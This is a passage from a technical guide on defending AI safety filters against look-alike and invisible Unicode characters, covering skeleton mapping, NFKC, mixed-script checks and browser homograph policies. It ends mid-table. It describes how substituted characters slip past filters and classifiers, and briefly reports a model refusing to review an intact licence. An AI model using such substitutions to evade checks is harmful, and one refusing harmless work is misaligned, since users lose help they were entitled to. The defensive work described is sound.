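The study's main results, including the 68 percent figure, use only part of the standard method. To compute a skeleton, the Unicode Consortium's standard deletes default-ignorable characters, a class that includes most invisible characters. Nemecek and colleagues left this step out to separate its effect from that of replacing look-alikes. They report results for the full method in an appendix, and the 19 percent figure given there is the one that applies to software that follows the standard. The study used Unicode 17.0, but the deletion step is still in the current text. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update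 UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text as changes. The standard also puts right-to-left text into display order before comparing it, which the study's character-by-character calculation does not cover.

Results differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The next table covers only swapped characters. It starts with the number of bits each character of ordinary text could carry before cleaning.

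| Language | Bits before cleaning | Left after NFC | Left after NFKC | Left after mixed-script detection | Left after skeleton mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.78 | 100% | 59% | 94% | 47% |
| Russian | 3.79 | 100% | 77% | 84% | 42% |
| Arabic | 3.94 | 99% | 47% | 97% | 13% |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 92% | 36% | 97% | 60% |
| Bengali | 1.53 | 99% | 87% | 53% | 30% |
| Thai | 0.76 | 100% | 90% | 64% | 18% |

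NFKC is most effective on Arabic and Japanese text. Unicode has many compatibility versions of Arabic letters for different positions in a word, and about half of the capacity for substitution in Japanese comes from characters with full-width versions, such as Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Bengali letters have almost no compatibility versions. Their look-alikes come mainly from related scripts such as Tirhuta, so NFKC misses them, though mixed-script detection catches many. An engineer who tested NFKC only on English and Japanese messages would greatly overestimate how well it works in Bengali.

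The percentages also apply to very different starting amounts. English keeps 59 percent of its 4.78 bits per character after NFKC, or about 2.8 bits, which is more than three times what Thai has before any cleaning. An English filter therefore still has more variants to handle than a Thai filter, even though NFKC removes a larger share of the English ones.

English keeps 94 percent of its capacity after mixed-script detection because most English letters also have many styled versions, which don't count as another script. Removing a few Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes from such a long list of options barely reduces the number of bits. However, the detector flagged 94.7 percent of English words when the researchers swapped every character they could, and that rate is the more useful figure for a filter that only has to detect that something is wrong.

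Some of the remaining capacity comes from outdated software. NFKC should merge every compatibility version of a letter with the ordinary one, but in the study it merged only 96 percent of the pairs. The researchers used Python's normalization library, whose data came from Unicode 14.0, and 158 of the 8,275 code points they tested were newer than that. A normalizer leaves characters missing from its data unchanged. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that any two versions from 4.1 onward give the same result only for characters that both include. Two components can both apply NFKC and still produce different results for a recently added character, so the inventory should record the version of the Unicode data as well as the form.

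The study probably overstates how well skeleton mapping works, because it altered the text using the same list of look-alikes that the mapping uses to restore it. The test could not include look-alikes missing from that list. Nemecek and colleagues say the list is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the scripts of India, so the low figure for Bengali is less reliable than the one for English. They also left out 1,207 code points that resemble only a sequence of characters, since these cannot replace a single letter.

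Within those limits, the watermark became undetectable in all 40 languages only when the researchers combined full skeleton mapping, compatibility decomposition, and the conversion of every kind of space to an ordinary one. A filter that combines these steps has to apply them in a carefully chosen order, because NFKC and the look-alike list convert some characters differently.

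## Detecting look-alike characters

Normalization doesn't change a Cyrillic о, so a filter needs another way to detect its resemblance to a Latin o. The usual reference is Unicode Technical Standard #39, which defines the skeleton mapping and mixed-script detection that Nemecek and colleagues tested. The Unicode Consortium released the latest version, 18.0.0, in August as *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026).

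The Unicode Consortium wrote its standard on look-alike characters for identifiers, such as user names, web addresses and the names of variables in a program. Identifiers are short, and someone who misreads one may trust the wrong account or website. The standard's methods suit comparing two names, but a safety filter has to search whole messages, often in several languages, where the same methods flag a lot of harmless text.

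### Computing a skeleton

The standard comes with a data file, confusables.txt, that gives thousands of characters a prototype, meaning the character or characters that represent everything of that shape. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and the prototype of œ is the two letters o and e. A character without an entry is its own prototype. To compute a skeleton, a program takes four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD. This splits accented letters, so the data file doesn't need an entry for every combination of letter and accent.
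2. Delete the default-ignorable characters, which include most invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the replacements can leave accents in the wrong order.

Two strings X and Y are look-alikes if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). When a string contains right-to-left letters, the program first puts its characters in display order, which matters most in source code.

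The standard's own example compares "paypal" with a version that has a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a.

| Step | All Latin | With two Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C |
| 1. NFD | No change | No change |
| 2. Delete default-ignorable characters | No change | No change |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | No change | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C |
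| 4. NFD | No change | No change |

Both strings end up with the same six code points, so they are look-alikes.

A skeleton is often misspelled, even when the original word was not. The data file maps both the digit 1 and the capital I to a lowercase l, because many fonts draw the three almost alike, so the skeleton of "Iced tea, table 1" is "lced tea, table l". The word list needs the same conversion, or the filter will miss "Iced tea" when a customer types it normally.

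Lowercasing has to match as well. The skeleton of "Iced" is "iced" if the filter lowercases the word first, and "lced" if it doesn't. The standard used to advise case folding for identifiers, but the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record a decision to delete that advice from version 18.

The standard also treats resemblance as transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X and Z count as look-alikes too. This puts the Turkish dotless ı in the same group as i, since the two look identical under an acute accent. The consortium accepts some such odd groupings because measuring degrees of resemblance would take more computing and more detailed data.

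### Finding mixed scripts

A skeleton is useful only for comparing strings, whereas mixed-script detection works on a single string by checking whether all its characters could belong to one writing system.

Unicode lists the scripts in which each character occurs. To this list the standard adds writing systems that combine scripts, such as Japanese, which uses Chinese characters along with two sets of its own, hiragana and katakana. It treats characters common to many scripts, such as the digit 1, as belonging to every script. If A(c) is the resulting set for a character c, the resolved script set of a string is the intersection of the sets for all its characters:

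R = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

The standard defines a string as mixed-script if R is empty and single-script otherwise, even if R contains several scripts. These examples come from the standard.

| String | Sets for its characters | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Circle" in Latin letters | {Latin, Han with Latin} for each | {Latin, Han with Latin} | Single-script |
| "Сirсlе" with three Cyrillic letters | {Cyrillic} for three, {Latin, Han with Latin} for three | Empty | Mixed-script |
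| "Circ1e" with a digit 1 | Every script for the 1, {Latin, Han with Latin} for the rest | {Latin, Han with Latin} | Single-script |
| "𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾" in mathematical letters | Every script for each | Every script | Single-script |
| "ねガ", one hiragana and one katakana character | {Hiragana, Japanese} and {Katakana, Japanese} | {Japanese} | Single-script |

A mixed-script check misses the cases in the third and fourth rows because replacing an ordinary letter with a digit or a mathematical letter doesn't make the string mixed-script. A filter needs skeletons or NFKC to catch these substitutions.

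Digits have a separate test. The Bengali digit ৪ means four but looks like an 8, so a person could read an order for ৪ coffees as an order for eight. For each digit in a string, the program finds the zero of its number system. If it finds two or more different zeros, the string mixes number systems.

Script sets also divide look-alike pairs into kinds.

| Kind of pair | Definition | The standard's example |
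|---|---|---|
| Single-script | Look-alikes whose resolved script sets overlap | "ljeto" (Croatian for "summer") in five code points, and "ǉeto", with lj as a single code point |
| Mixed-script | Look-alikes whose resolved script sets do not overlap | "paypal" and the version with two Cyrillic letters |
| Whole-script | A mixed-script pair in which each string is itself single-script | "scope" in Latin and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic |

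Mixed-script detection catches only one of the three altered strings in this table, "paypal". It misses the Cyrillic "ѕсоре" because every letter is Cyrillic. Comparing skeletons catches all three, but only if the filter already has the original word on its list.

### Restriction levels

Many legitimate names mix scripts, so the standard defines six levels of strictness, and a website can choose the level that user names must meet. The "profile" in the table lists the characters that the site allows in names, and the consortium supplies a recommended profile.

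| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters in the profile | cafe |
| 2. Single Script | Any single-script string | café |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Also Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Chinese and its phonetic letters | Tシャツ ("T-shirt" in Japanese) |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Thai |
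| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the profile | soup of the day |

Level 4 excludes Cyrillic and Greek, which supply many of the best-known Latin look-alikes. The levels do not measure how suspicious a string is. The Cyrillic "ѕсоре" meets level 2, while "β-carotene" meets only level 5 because it combines Greek with Latin.

"Soup of the day" gets level 6 because it contains spaces, which the recommended profile doesn't allow in identifiers. Nearly every English sentence would get the same result. An engineer applying the levels to messages has to split the text into words first or remove the profile from the test.

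### Why the standard expects false alarms

Besides comparing two given strings, the standard describes two ways to test whether a string has a look-alike that uses another script. The first looks only for look-alikes written entirely in the other script. "Scope" has one because Cyrillic has a counterpart for each of its letters. The second also allows look-alikes that mix scripts, so it flags far more strings, even "the", since a Cyrillic е can replace the last letter.

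The Unicode Consortium therefore says that these tests are likely to flag many legitimate strings, and it singles out Latin and Cyrillic text for whole-script look-alikes. In *Deprecating confusablesWholeScript.txt*, a proposal from one of the standard's main authors, Davis (2015) complained that an earlier data file made software that blocked whole-script look-alikes "overly restrictive". The consortium suggests finding out which scripts a string's look-alikes belong to and using context to judge whether they are suspect. Browsers have to make this judgment for domain names.

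A filter can avoid most of this by comparing skeletons with those of its listed words. It then flags "ѕсоре" only if "scope" is on the list. Some false alarms remain, even in plain ASCII. For example, programmers abbreviate "accessibility" as "a11y", which has the same skeleton as "ally". If the filter also keeps an ordinary normalized copy of the message, it can tell whether the listed word itself appeared or only a look-alike, and treat a look-alike as weaker evidence.

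### Why skeletons are only for comparison

The consortium describes the skeleton as an intermediate form, similar to a hash code (a value computed from data to speed up comparison). The skeleton is unsuitable for display because the replacements can leave a mix of scripts. The consortium also says it should "definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". A system that saved skeletons as user names would turn "a11y" into "ally" and could no longer distinguish customers with those two names.

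The same objection applies to passing a skeleton to a classifier or a language model. "Lced tea, table l" contains two errors that the customer didn't make, and a classifier trained on normal text may score it differently from the original. The lookup table in Creanga and Dinu's test was narrower and didn't need to change digits or capitals that were already ASCII.

Stored skeletons also go out of date, because the consortium adds, removes and changes entries and doesn't guarantee that a character will keep its prototype. In January 2026, *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* (Scherer and Hadley, 2026) reported that the data files now mapped the danda, the mark that ends a sentence in Hindi, to the vertical bar (|). A Hindi sentence that ends in a danda therefore has a different skeleton under the new data. If a filter's word list has skeletons from one version and its message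 checker uses another, identical text can fail to match. The consortium says systems can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version, and anyone who stores skeletons must recompute them after an update.

An update can also break software that skips part of the standard procedure. The data file's maintainers removed the entries for the ohm sign, the kelvin sign and many duplicate Chinese characters. The removal does not affect the standard procedure, because step 1 replaces those characters before the program consults the file. But a program that skips step 1 and uses the file as a simple lookup table would stop converting the kelvin sign to a K once it loaded the new file. The Unicode Consortium advises on its *Unicode 18.0.0* page that some changes in the release may require modifications to existing software.

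### Where NFKC gives a different letter

Anyone building a filter that uses both NFKC and skeletons has to decide which to apply first. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, Paul Wood (paultendo) compared the lowercased results of the two conversions in Unicode 16 and found 31 characters for which the results were different Latin letters or digits.

| Characters | Number | Look-alike data | NFKC |
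|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | f | s |
| Styled versions of capital I | 16 | l | i |
| Styled versions of the digit 0 | 7 | o | 0 |
| Styled versions of the digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

The long s is a form of s that eighteenth-century printers used in words such as "Congreſs". The look-alike data correctly maps it to f, since it looks like one, while NFKC goes by a character's meaning and correctly converts it to s.

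Suppose a customer pastes "ſoup" from an old cookbook into a message, and "soup" is on the filter's word list.

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Skeleton only | foup |
| Skeleton, then NFKC | foup |
| NFKC, then skeleton | soup |

Only the last order finds the word, because once the skeleton has changed the long s to an f, no later step can recover the s. The opposite mistake can occur when scanning software misreads an old f as a long s and produces "ſish", which NFKC turns into "sish" and the skeleton turns into "fish". To find both words, the filter has to check the skeletons of both the original and the NFKC copy.

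The other 30 conflicts matter less than Wood's total suggests, at least for a filter that applies the whole standard procedure. NFKC turns a bold capital I into a plain I, which the data file maps to l, the same result as without NFKC. The styled digits also have the same skeleton with or without NFKC. If the filter lowercases the text between the two steps, the 16 capital I's conflict again, because I becomes i before the filter computes the skeleton. Without that lowercasing, the long s is the only one of the 31 characters whose skeleton depends on whether NFKC came first.

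The conflicts matter more to developers who build their own lookup table from the data file. A table that turns styled digits into letters changes "account10", written with a mathematical 1, into "accountlo". Wood recommends applying NFKC first and then using a shorter list that omits the characters NFKC already turns into plain letters or digits. A published script makes this list from the official file, keeping only characters that resemble a Latin letter or digit, which reduces about 6,565 entries to 613.

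Wood later found that most software with a look-alike check doesn't apply NFKC first. According to Wood's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the standard and the Chromium browser use NFD, the programming language Rust uses NFC, and Django, a web framework, uses no normalization. Two libraries that offer "confusable detection" may therefore disagree about a full-width letter.

Wood reported the 31 conflicts to the Unicode Consortium as a gap in the standard's documentation, and version 18 doesn't fill it. Steps 1 and 4 still use NFD, and the text has no rule for combining skeletons with NFKC. The Consortium discussed an item on look-alike data for compatibility-equivalent sequences in April 2026, but the minutes record only that it needed no action. The number of conflicts depends on the data file and on the Unicode version built into the programming language, so developers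 who have moved to version 18 should rerun Wood's script instead of relying on the count of 31.

### From names to messages

For user names, Wood's rule is to apply NFKC and then reject any name containing a character from the shorter list. That is reasonable for a site whose names are in Latin letters. A filter that applied the rule to messages would block nearly all Russian text, because the list includes the Cyrillic а.

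The standard's email rules treat identifiers and free text differently. The part of an address before the @ sign has to meet a restriction level and can't mix number systems. The display name, which is the sender's name in quotation marks, may mix scripts and include emoji. A message to a chatbot is more like the display name.

Mixed-script detection is of little use on a whole message, because a Russian customer who asks about the "Wi-Fi" mixes Cyrillic and Latin. Checking each word separately works better, but the results still depend on the language. A filter that flags every mixed-script word would flag the Japanese word for T-shirt, "Tシャツ", because Latin and katakana have no writing system in common under the standard's definitions. It would accept the Chinese word, "T恤", because the standard recognizes a writing system that combines Chinese characters with Latin letters. Level 3 accepts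 both words. Russian compounds such as "IT-отдел" ("IT department") pass if the filter also splits words at hyphens, but then "Toys-Я-Us" passes too.

Skeletons cause a different kind of false alarm in multilingual text. The Russian word "сор" means "litter", and its skeleton is "cop". If "cop" is on the word list, the filter will flag a Russian message about sweeping the floor. The match is correct by the standard's definition, so improving the data would not remove it. A Cyrillic "сор" is ordinary among Russian words but strange in an English sentence, so an engineer can give a skeleton match more weight when the word's script differs from that of its neighbors. This won't help with very short messages, which may have no neighboring words to compare.

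The recommended profile is an even worse guide to free text. It excludes the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian needs, and all scripts that are not in widespread everyday use. One of these is the script of Buginese, an Indonesian language with several million speakers. In 2025 the organization that runs Indonesia's .id domain asked the consortium to reclassify the script, arguing that its excluded status held back adoption. Scherer and Hadley replied that this was a misunderstanding, because people can use a script in general without its being approved for security-sensitive names. A filter that flags every character outside the profile wrongly applies the standard for such names to general text, and would block any message in Buginese script.

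The consortium also mentions an optional check for whether all the characters in a string are normally used to write at least one language in common. Unicode publishes these character lists by language in its Common Locale Data Repository. On messages, the check would have to run word by word, and it would still flag formulas and unusual names. The standard includes no false-alarm rates for any of its tests on ordinary messages, so the engineer has to measure them on the service's own traffic.

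### Look-alikes missing from the data

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. When a pair of look-alike characters is missing from the data file, the skeletons differ and the filter reports nothing.

Some of the gaps are in familiar scripts. Wood had to add eight Latin small capitals, which are shaped like capitals but are the height of lowercase letters. The German ß and the Greek β were missing until at least 2021, when a user pointed out the resemblance and a Unicode Consortium working group recommended adding them.

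Coverage of other scripts has taken longer. The changes that Scherer and Hadley reported in January 2026 included 23 entries, most of them for Thaana (the script of the Maldives), Khmer and other Asian scripts. These came from suggestions that a contributor, David Corbett, made in 2018 and 2019. The group gave them priority because the recommended profile allows both characters in each pair to appear in names. Pairs that can't appear in names come later, although they can appear in a message.

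Reviewing look-alike Chinese characters takes specialist knowledge. Pournader (2026), in *Request for review of CJK confusables*, asked another working group to check a list of proposed pairs because the group that maintains the data "lacks the expertise to review these thoroughly". In April the committee accepted all but one of the pairs for "a future version of the standard". More Chinese pairs were on the Unicode Consortium's task list after its next autumn meeting. A filter that uses version 18 data will therefore miss some look-alikes the committee already knows about.

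The data format causes another gap. Each entry maps a single code point to another code point or to a sequence, so the file can't record two sequences that look alike when their individual characters do not. For example, the standard notes that the Tamil word "shri" can begin with either of two letters that normally look quite different, but both spellings look identical on some very common platforms. *Proposal to Add Data for Pairs of Identical sequences* (Freytag, 2022) listed eight such pairs that were missing from the data, and its companion, *Proposal to Add Data for Pairs of Confusable sequences*, proposed others that are only similar. Version 18 still describes the limitation.

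Which pairs belong in the file depends partly on the font. In *Confusables in Balinese, Javanese, and Kawi*, Lindenberg (2023) proposed new pairs for three Indonesian scripts but also asked the consortium to stop listing some existing pairs as identical by design, because type designers do not always use the same glyphs for them. Contributors to the data mainly examined the fonts that operating systems use in menus and address bars, and dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes.

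That rule is sensible for protecting people from misleading names, but it fits a language model less well, because a model may recognize a word even when a substituted character looks clearly wrong to a person. The file lists characters that people confuse, and it was not designed to cover every substitution that leaves a word recognizable to a model.

Developers can fill gaps in the official data that affect their own users. One contributor to that data ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and an engineer can do the same with the common fonts for a single language. The standard permits extra entries as long as the developer lists exactly what they added or removed.

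## Deciding what to do with suspicious text: how browsers treat look-alike domain names

A filter that finds "menu" spelled with a Cyrillic е could accept the message as it is, convert the letter to a Latin e, show the text in a form that reveals the difference, warn someone, or refuse the message. The best response depends on how much harm each one does when the text is innocent. Browser developers have faced this choice with look-alike domain names since 2005, and much of their argument took place in public bug reports.

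### Internationalized domain names

The domain name system, which finds the numerical address of a website, works with unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name can contain other characters because software converts each label (a part of the name between dots) to ASCII before looking it up. The encoding is called Punycode, and encoded labels begin with "xn--". For example, "café" becomes "xn--caf-dma". The conversion also normalizes the label, so both versions of "café" lead to the same site if all the software does this correctly. specification.website's *Internationalised Domain Names (IDN)* includes among its common mistakes a site that accepts a name at registration but rejects it at login because two libraries normalize it differently.

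A browser can therefore show the same address in two ways. Punycode is unreadable, but it exposes a look-alike, and the link still works.

### From the first demonstration to Chrome's fix

Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the danger of look-alike domain names in their 2002 paper, *The Homograph Attack*, for which they registered a version of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters. Three years later, after a report from Eric Johanson, Mozilla (2005) temporarily made Firefox display every internationalized name as Punycode. Apple chose a narrower restriction for Safari, disallowing scripts with Latin look-alikes by default. Gruber (2005), who writes about Apple, called this a good solution because it still allowed names in Asian languages.

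Mozilla then restored normal display for a list of top-level domains (endings such as .org) whose registries, the organizations that run them, had rules against look-alikes. CircleID, an internet industry news site, reported that the list had 21 entries. By 2012 the list was becoming hard to maintain. Many registries had never applied, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, was about to open many new top-level domains. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that Firefox therefore began checking whether a label mixed scripts. Mozilla knew that a name written entirely in look-alike letters from one script would pass, but considered this a minor problem.

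In *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (2017), Xudong Zheng described registering a .com name that looked like Apple's but used only Cyrillic letters. Because the name did not mix scripts, Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it in Cyrillic. In the fonts Chrome and Firefox used, it was indistinguishable from Apple's real domain. Safari was not vulnerable.

Zheng had reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox in January 2017, and Chrome 58 shipped with a fix. In Mozilla's bug report on the problem, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, Daniel Veditz explains that the fix made Chrome show Punycode if all the Cyrillic letters in a label belonged to a set of 22 look-alikes and the top-level domain was in ASCII. During Chromium's review of the change, an engineer pointed out that the test should compare only letters, since a hyphen doesn't make a name less deceptive.

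The fix affected about 2,800 of roughly one million internationalized .com names. Veditz asked how many of the affected names were legitimate, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

Mozilla at first decided against a similar fix. Gervase Markham, who had shaped the Firefox policy, argued that a registry can stop customers from registering look-alikes of each other's names, whereas a browser would penalize people who had bought Cyrillic names in good faith. He also objected to treating Cyrillic as a second-class script, and asked how English speakers would feel if Russians had invented the internet and Latin names that resembled Cyrillic ones didn't display properly.

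Critics replied that a browser should protect its users even when someone else caused the problem, as browsers do when they stop trusting a careless certificate authority. Veditz added that registries have no control over subdomains, the labels a domain's owner adds in front of the registered name. These objections are strong, because a user who sees two addresses that look identical can't know which registry failed to do its job. They give browsers good reason to intervene, though not to treat every Cyrillic name as a threat.

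Mozilla told Krebs on Security (2018) that restrictions on mixing scripts had solved nearly all such spoofing, and that Firefox also used Safe Browsing, a Google service that identifies known dangerous sites. Mozilla later changed its policy. In August 2024, one of its engineers announced a fix for all-Cyrillic look-alikes and other improvements for Firefox 131 (Mozilla, *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*).

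### Chromium's current policy

Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out a separate decision for each label. The browser first converts the label from Punycode to Unicode, then goes through the following tests in order. It shows Punycode if any of them applies:

1. The conversion produces an error, for example because the label starts with a combining mark.
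2. A character is outside the set that the Unicode security standard allows in identifiers.
3. A character is on Chromium's own list of disallowed characters.
4. The label contains a forbidden mixture of scripts.
5. The label mixes number systems.
6. It contains an invisible character, such as a repeated accent that draws on top of the first.
7. A character appears in an unusual place, such as the Catalan raised dot anywhere except between two l's.
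8. The label is a mixed-script look-alike under the standard's test.
9. The label is a whole-script look-alike, and its top-level domain doesn't suit that script.
10. The label contains only digits and characters that resemble digits.
11. The label matches a pattern that the developers consider dangerous.
12. After removal of accents, the skeleton of the registered name matches that of a popular domain.

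The script-mixing test is slightly stricter than the standard's "highly restrictive" level. Only ASCII Latin letters may appear beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so a label can combine Japanese characters with "cafe" but not with "café". When Chromium's developers adopted this level, in coordination with Mozilla, they reasoned that the stricter rule would affect few legitimate names because the major registries already banned most other mixtures with Latin. The rule also let them remove several special cases.

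The whole-script test takes the top-level domain into account. A Cyrillic label that looks Latin appears as Punycode under .com but in Cyrillic under .ru, where Russian names are common.

The comparison with popular domains covers accented Latin letters, which the script tests can't catch because they belong to the same script as the letters they imitate. It also puts a business at a disadvantage if its real name is an accented version of a popular one.

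Chrome also replaces the page with a full-screen warning if the name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently used. It skips the warning if the user visits the suspicious site fairly often, if the site is on a list of known domains, or if the user has clicked "Ignore" in the same tab. An owner who registers an accented version of a name can avoid the warning by redirecting visitors to the main site. All these checks run on the user's device.

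Chrome therefore interrupts people only when a name resembles a particular site they might have meant to visit. If a label only has an odd mixture of scripts, Chrome displays it as Punycode, which inconveniences its owner but leaves the site accessible. Chromium's developers write that using either response too widely would make the web harder to use for people around the world.

### Firefox and Safari

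Firefox now has many of the same tests. After someone reported a way past its Punycode checks, Mozilla adopted rules from Chromium in Firefox 110. The current rules are in *nsIDNService.cpp*, a Firefox 147 source file that the Linux distribution Debian republishes. They forbid mixing Cyrillic and Latin letters in the same label and restrict some letters to the domains of countries that use them. For example, Firefox displays the Azerbaijani letter ə normally only in .az domains.

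The file also contains a test for whole-script Cyrillic look-alikes, which runs if a browser setting is on. Its list has 28 letters, some of which only roughly resemble Latin ones. The Russian word for soup, "суп", uses only listed letters, so Firefox would show it as Punycode under .com. "Кафе" ("café") contains ф, which isn't on the list, so it would appear in Cyrillic. Under .ru, both words would appear in Cyrillic.

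Safari's engine, WebKit, starts from a list of permitted scripts. The list in Debian's Linux version of WebKit (*URLHelpers.cpp*) includes Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and Tamil but not Cyrillic, Greek or Bengali. Apple's own systems can load a different list from a file. WebKit makes exceptions for 14 Cyrillic top-level domains, each with its own permitted letters. A Russian name therefore appears in Cyrillic under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain, but as Punycode under .com or .ru.

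| Name | Chromium | Firefox 147 | WebKit (Linux version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin mixed with Cyrillic | Punycode | Punycode | Punycode |
| Cyrillic look-alike of a Latin name, under .com | Punycode | Punycode if the setting is on | Punycode |
| "Кафе" under .рф | Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Cyrillic |
| Accented version of a popular name | Punycode | No comparison with popular names | No comparison with popular names |

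Zheng's demonstration failed in Safari because WebKit's policy hides every Cyrillic .com name, whether or not it looks like anything else. WebKit also treats ọ as a look-alike, although Vietnamese uses it in common words such as "học" ("to study"). According to a comment in the same file, WebKit exempts the dotless ı because Turkish needs it. Such exceptions depend on which languages the developers considered.

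Smaller languages have the same problem at Mozilla. *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts* is a request to display domain names in scripts such as Javanese. One objection was that the change would also allow Cherokee, most of whose characters resemble Latin capitals, so Javanese speakers had to wait for a solution to the Cherokee problem.

### An outside test and the changes since

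Hang Hu and colleagues tested these defences in a study presented at USENIX Security 2021. They ran more than 9,000 test cases on five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions released between January 2015 and April 2020, and recorded how each browser displayed the names. Every browser missed some look-alikes, and newer versions were not always stricter. In a separate experiment with users, names that passed the browsers' checks were still deceptive.

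Those results describe browsers that are now more than six years old. They predate the Firefox rules on Cyrillic look-alikes and country-specific letters, so they are unsuitable for ranking current browsers. They are more useful as evidence that every release needs testing, since an update can weaken a defence.

The weakness with Latin letters has lasted longer. In 2020, University of Illinois researchers reported in Mozilla's *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs* that Chrome consistently displayed some look-alikes of this kind. A later report to Mozilla described a real phishing site that copied a company's website and put a bar over one letter of the company's name, and the reporter said Chromium was affected too. Chromium compares the whole registered name, including its ending, with the entries on its list, so a .net imitation of a .com site may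 not match.

Mozilla's *IDN spoofing*, a request for Firefox to compare domain names with those of popular sites, was still open in August 2025. Jonathan Kew, a Firefox developer, objected that the web should not favor popular sites. Another participant replied that phishers profit most from imitating popular sites, so even an unfair list would protect the most people. Chrome partly addresses Kew's objection by extending its warning to imitations of sites the user has recently visited, even obscure ones.

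### What carries over to a prompt

The browser policies depend on several features of domain names. A label is short and usually contains one name, so Latin and Cyrillic rarely belong together in it. A registry can reject a bad name before anyone sees it. The browser has a list of names worth protecting, and it can display a suspicious name in Punycode without breaking the link.

A prompt has none of these advantages. It can run to thousands of words and mix scripts for legitimate reasons, as when a student asks for help translating a Russian menu. Nobody approves prompts in advance. A word-list filter has terms to compare against, but a classifier judges the meaning of a whole message, and no list can cover every way of phrasing a harmful request. Punycode has no good equivalent for prompts, because a message rewritten as code points would be unreadable to a person and harder for a model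 to answer.

The next table matches each response to its closest equivalent in a filter.

| Response | In a browser | In a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Display the name in its own script | Pass the message unchanged |
| Convert | Not used, because the Latin name may have a different owner | Replace look-alikes with ordinary letters |
| Show in another form | Punycode | Mark the unusual characters for a reviewer or judge |
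| Warn | Full-page warning | Ask the user to confirm or retype a word |
| Refuse | Block known dangerous sites | Block the message |

The use of context carries over best, because a filter can work out which script to expect from neighboring words, much as Chromium does from the top-level domain. The language of the user's software is a worse guide. Chrome stopped using language settings for this purpose in version 51, and Markham pointed out that many people who read Cyrillic use the English version of Windows. A chatbot that accepted Cyrillic only from customers with a Russian interface would wrongly reject Cyrillic text from these people.

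Filter developers should also copy browser developers' practice of counting the names a rule affects. An early Chrome proposal, described in a report to Mozilla, would have hidden about 2,000 in a million .com names, well over 90 percent of them because they contained characters outside the permitted set. The Cyrillic fix later affected about 0.3 percent of internationalized .com names. Those names still worked, but if a filter refused the same share of a million daily messages, about 2,800 requests would go unanswered.

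Jungshik Shin, who wrote the Chromium fix, noted in the Mozilla discussion that a browser has only the domain name to work with, while Safe Browsing has much more information. Safe Browsing's weakness is speed, since an attacker can register a domain and use it within hours. A filter in front of a model has the entire message when it makes its decision, so there is less reason for it than for a browser to act on an unusual character alone.

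### Refusing or converting

Refusing suspicious text avoids having to guess what an ambiguous character, such as the long s, was supposed to be. It also lets honest users know that something went wrong without giving dishonest ones anything useful. Refusal suits short fields with a known alphabet, such as a discount code, where the user can type the text again.

Refusing ordinary messages harms people who have done nothing unusual by their own standards. Someone who pastes a paragraph from a PDF may not know which letter caused the problem or how to replace it, and someone writing in Buginese can't rephrase the message in different characters. Refusal can also reject good text along with bad. In Wood's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to review a software licence that was intact.

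Conversion avoids these interruptions and lets the filter search for the ordinary word. But if the model also receives the converted text, it may confidently answer a question the user did not ask. Suppose a customer pastes a web address and asks whether it belongs to their bank. If one letter is Cyrillic, conversion replaces it, removing the only evidence of fraud. The assistant then receives the bank's real address and says that it is genuine. A strict refusal would not help this customer either, but it would avoid the false reassurance.

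As with NFKC, the better default is to convert only the filter's copy of the text and judge it by the policy for plain text. An altered spelling shouldn't be enough to block a harmless request. The customer with the suspicious address then gets an answer based on the original characters, ideally with a note that one letter is Cyrillic. Incomplete conversion can still let harmful text through, so services where a single miss would do serious harm have a better case for refusing words they can't resolve.

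Warnings work only if someone can act on them. A customer can retype a word in a chat window, but an assistant reading a web page has nobody to ask about the spelling. If the filter refused the whole page, anyone able to post a comment there could stop assistants from reading it. The application can instead leave out the suspicious passage and tell the user it did so.

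## Deciding which invisible characters to remove

Warning customers about invisible characters or refusing their messages does little good, because customers can't see these characters to correct them, as they could with a stray Cyrillic letter. Software usually adds the characters. Keyboards insert them in Persian words, phones insert them in emojis, and copied text carries them over from web pages. The cleaning step therefore has to remove the right ones without the customer's help.

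Deleting every invisible character is easy to program, but it misspells Persian words and changes the Welsh flag emoji to a plain black flag. Leaving them all in lets text that people can't see reach the model. Each group of characters needs its own rule, which can differ between the copy that the filter searches and the copy that the model receives.

### What invisible characters are for

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, explains why most of these characters exist.

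| Character or group | Purpose | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
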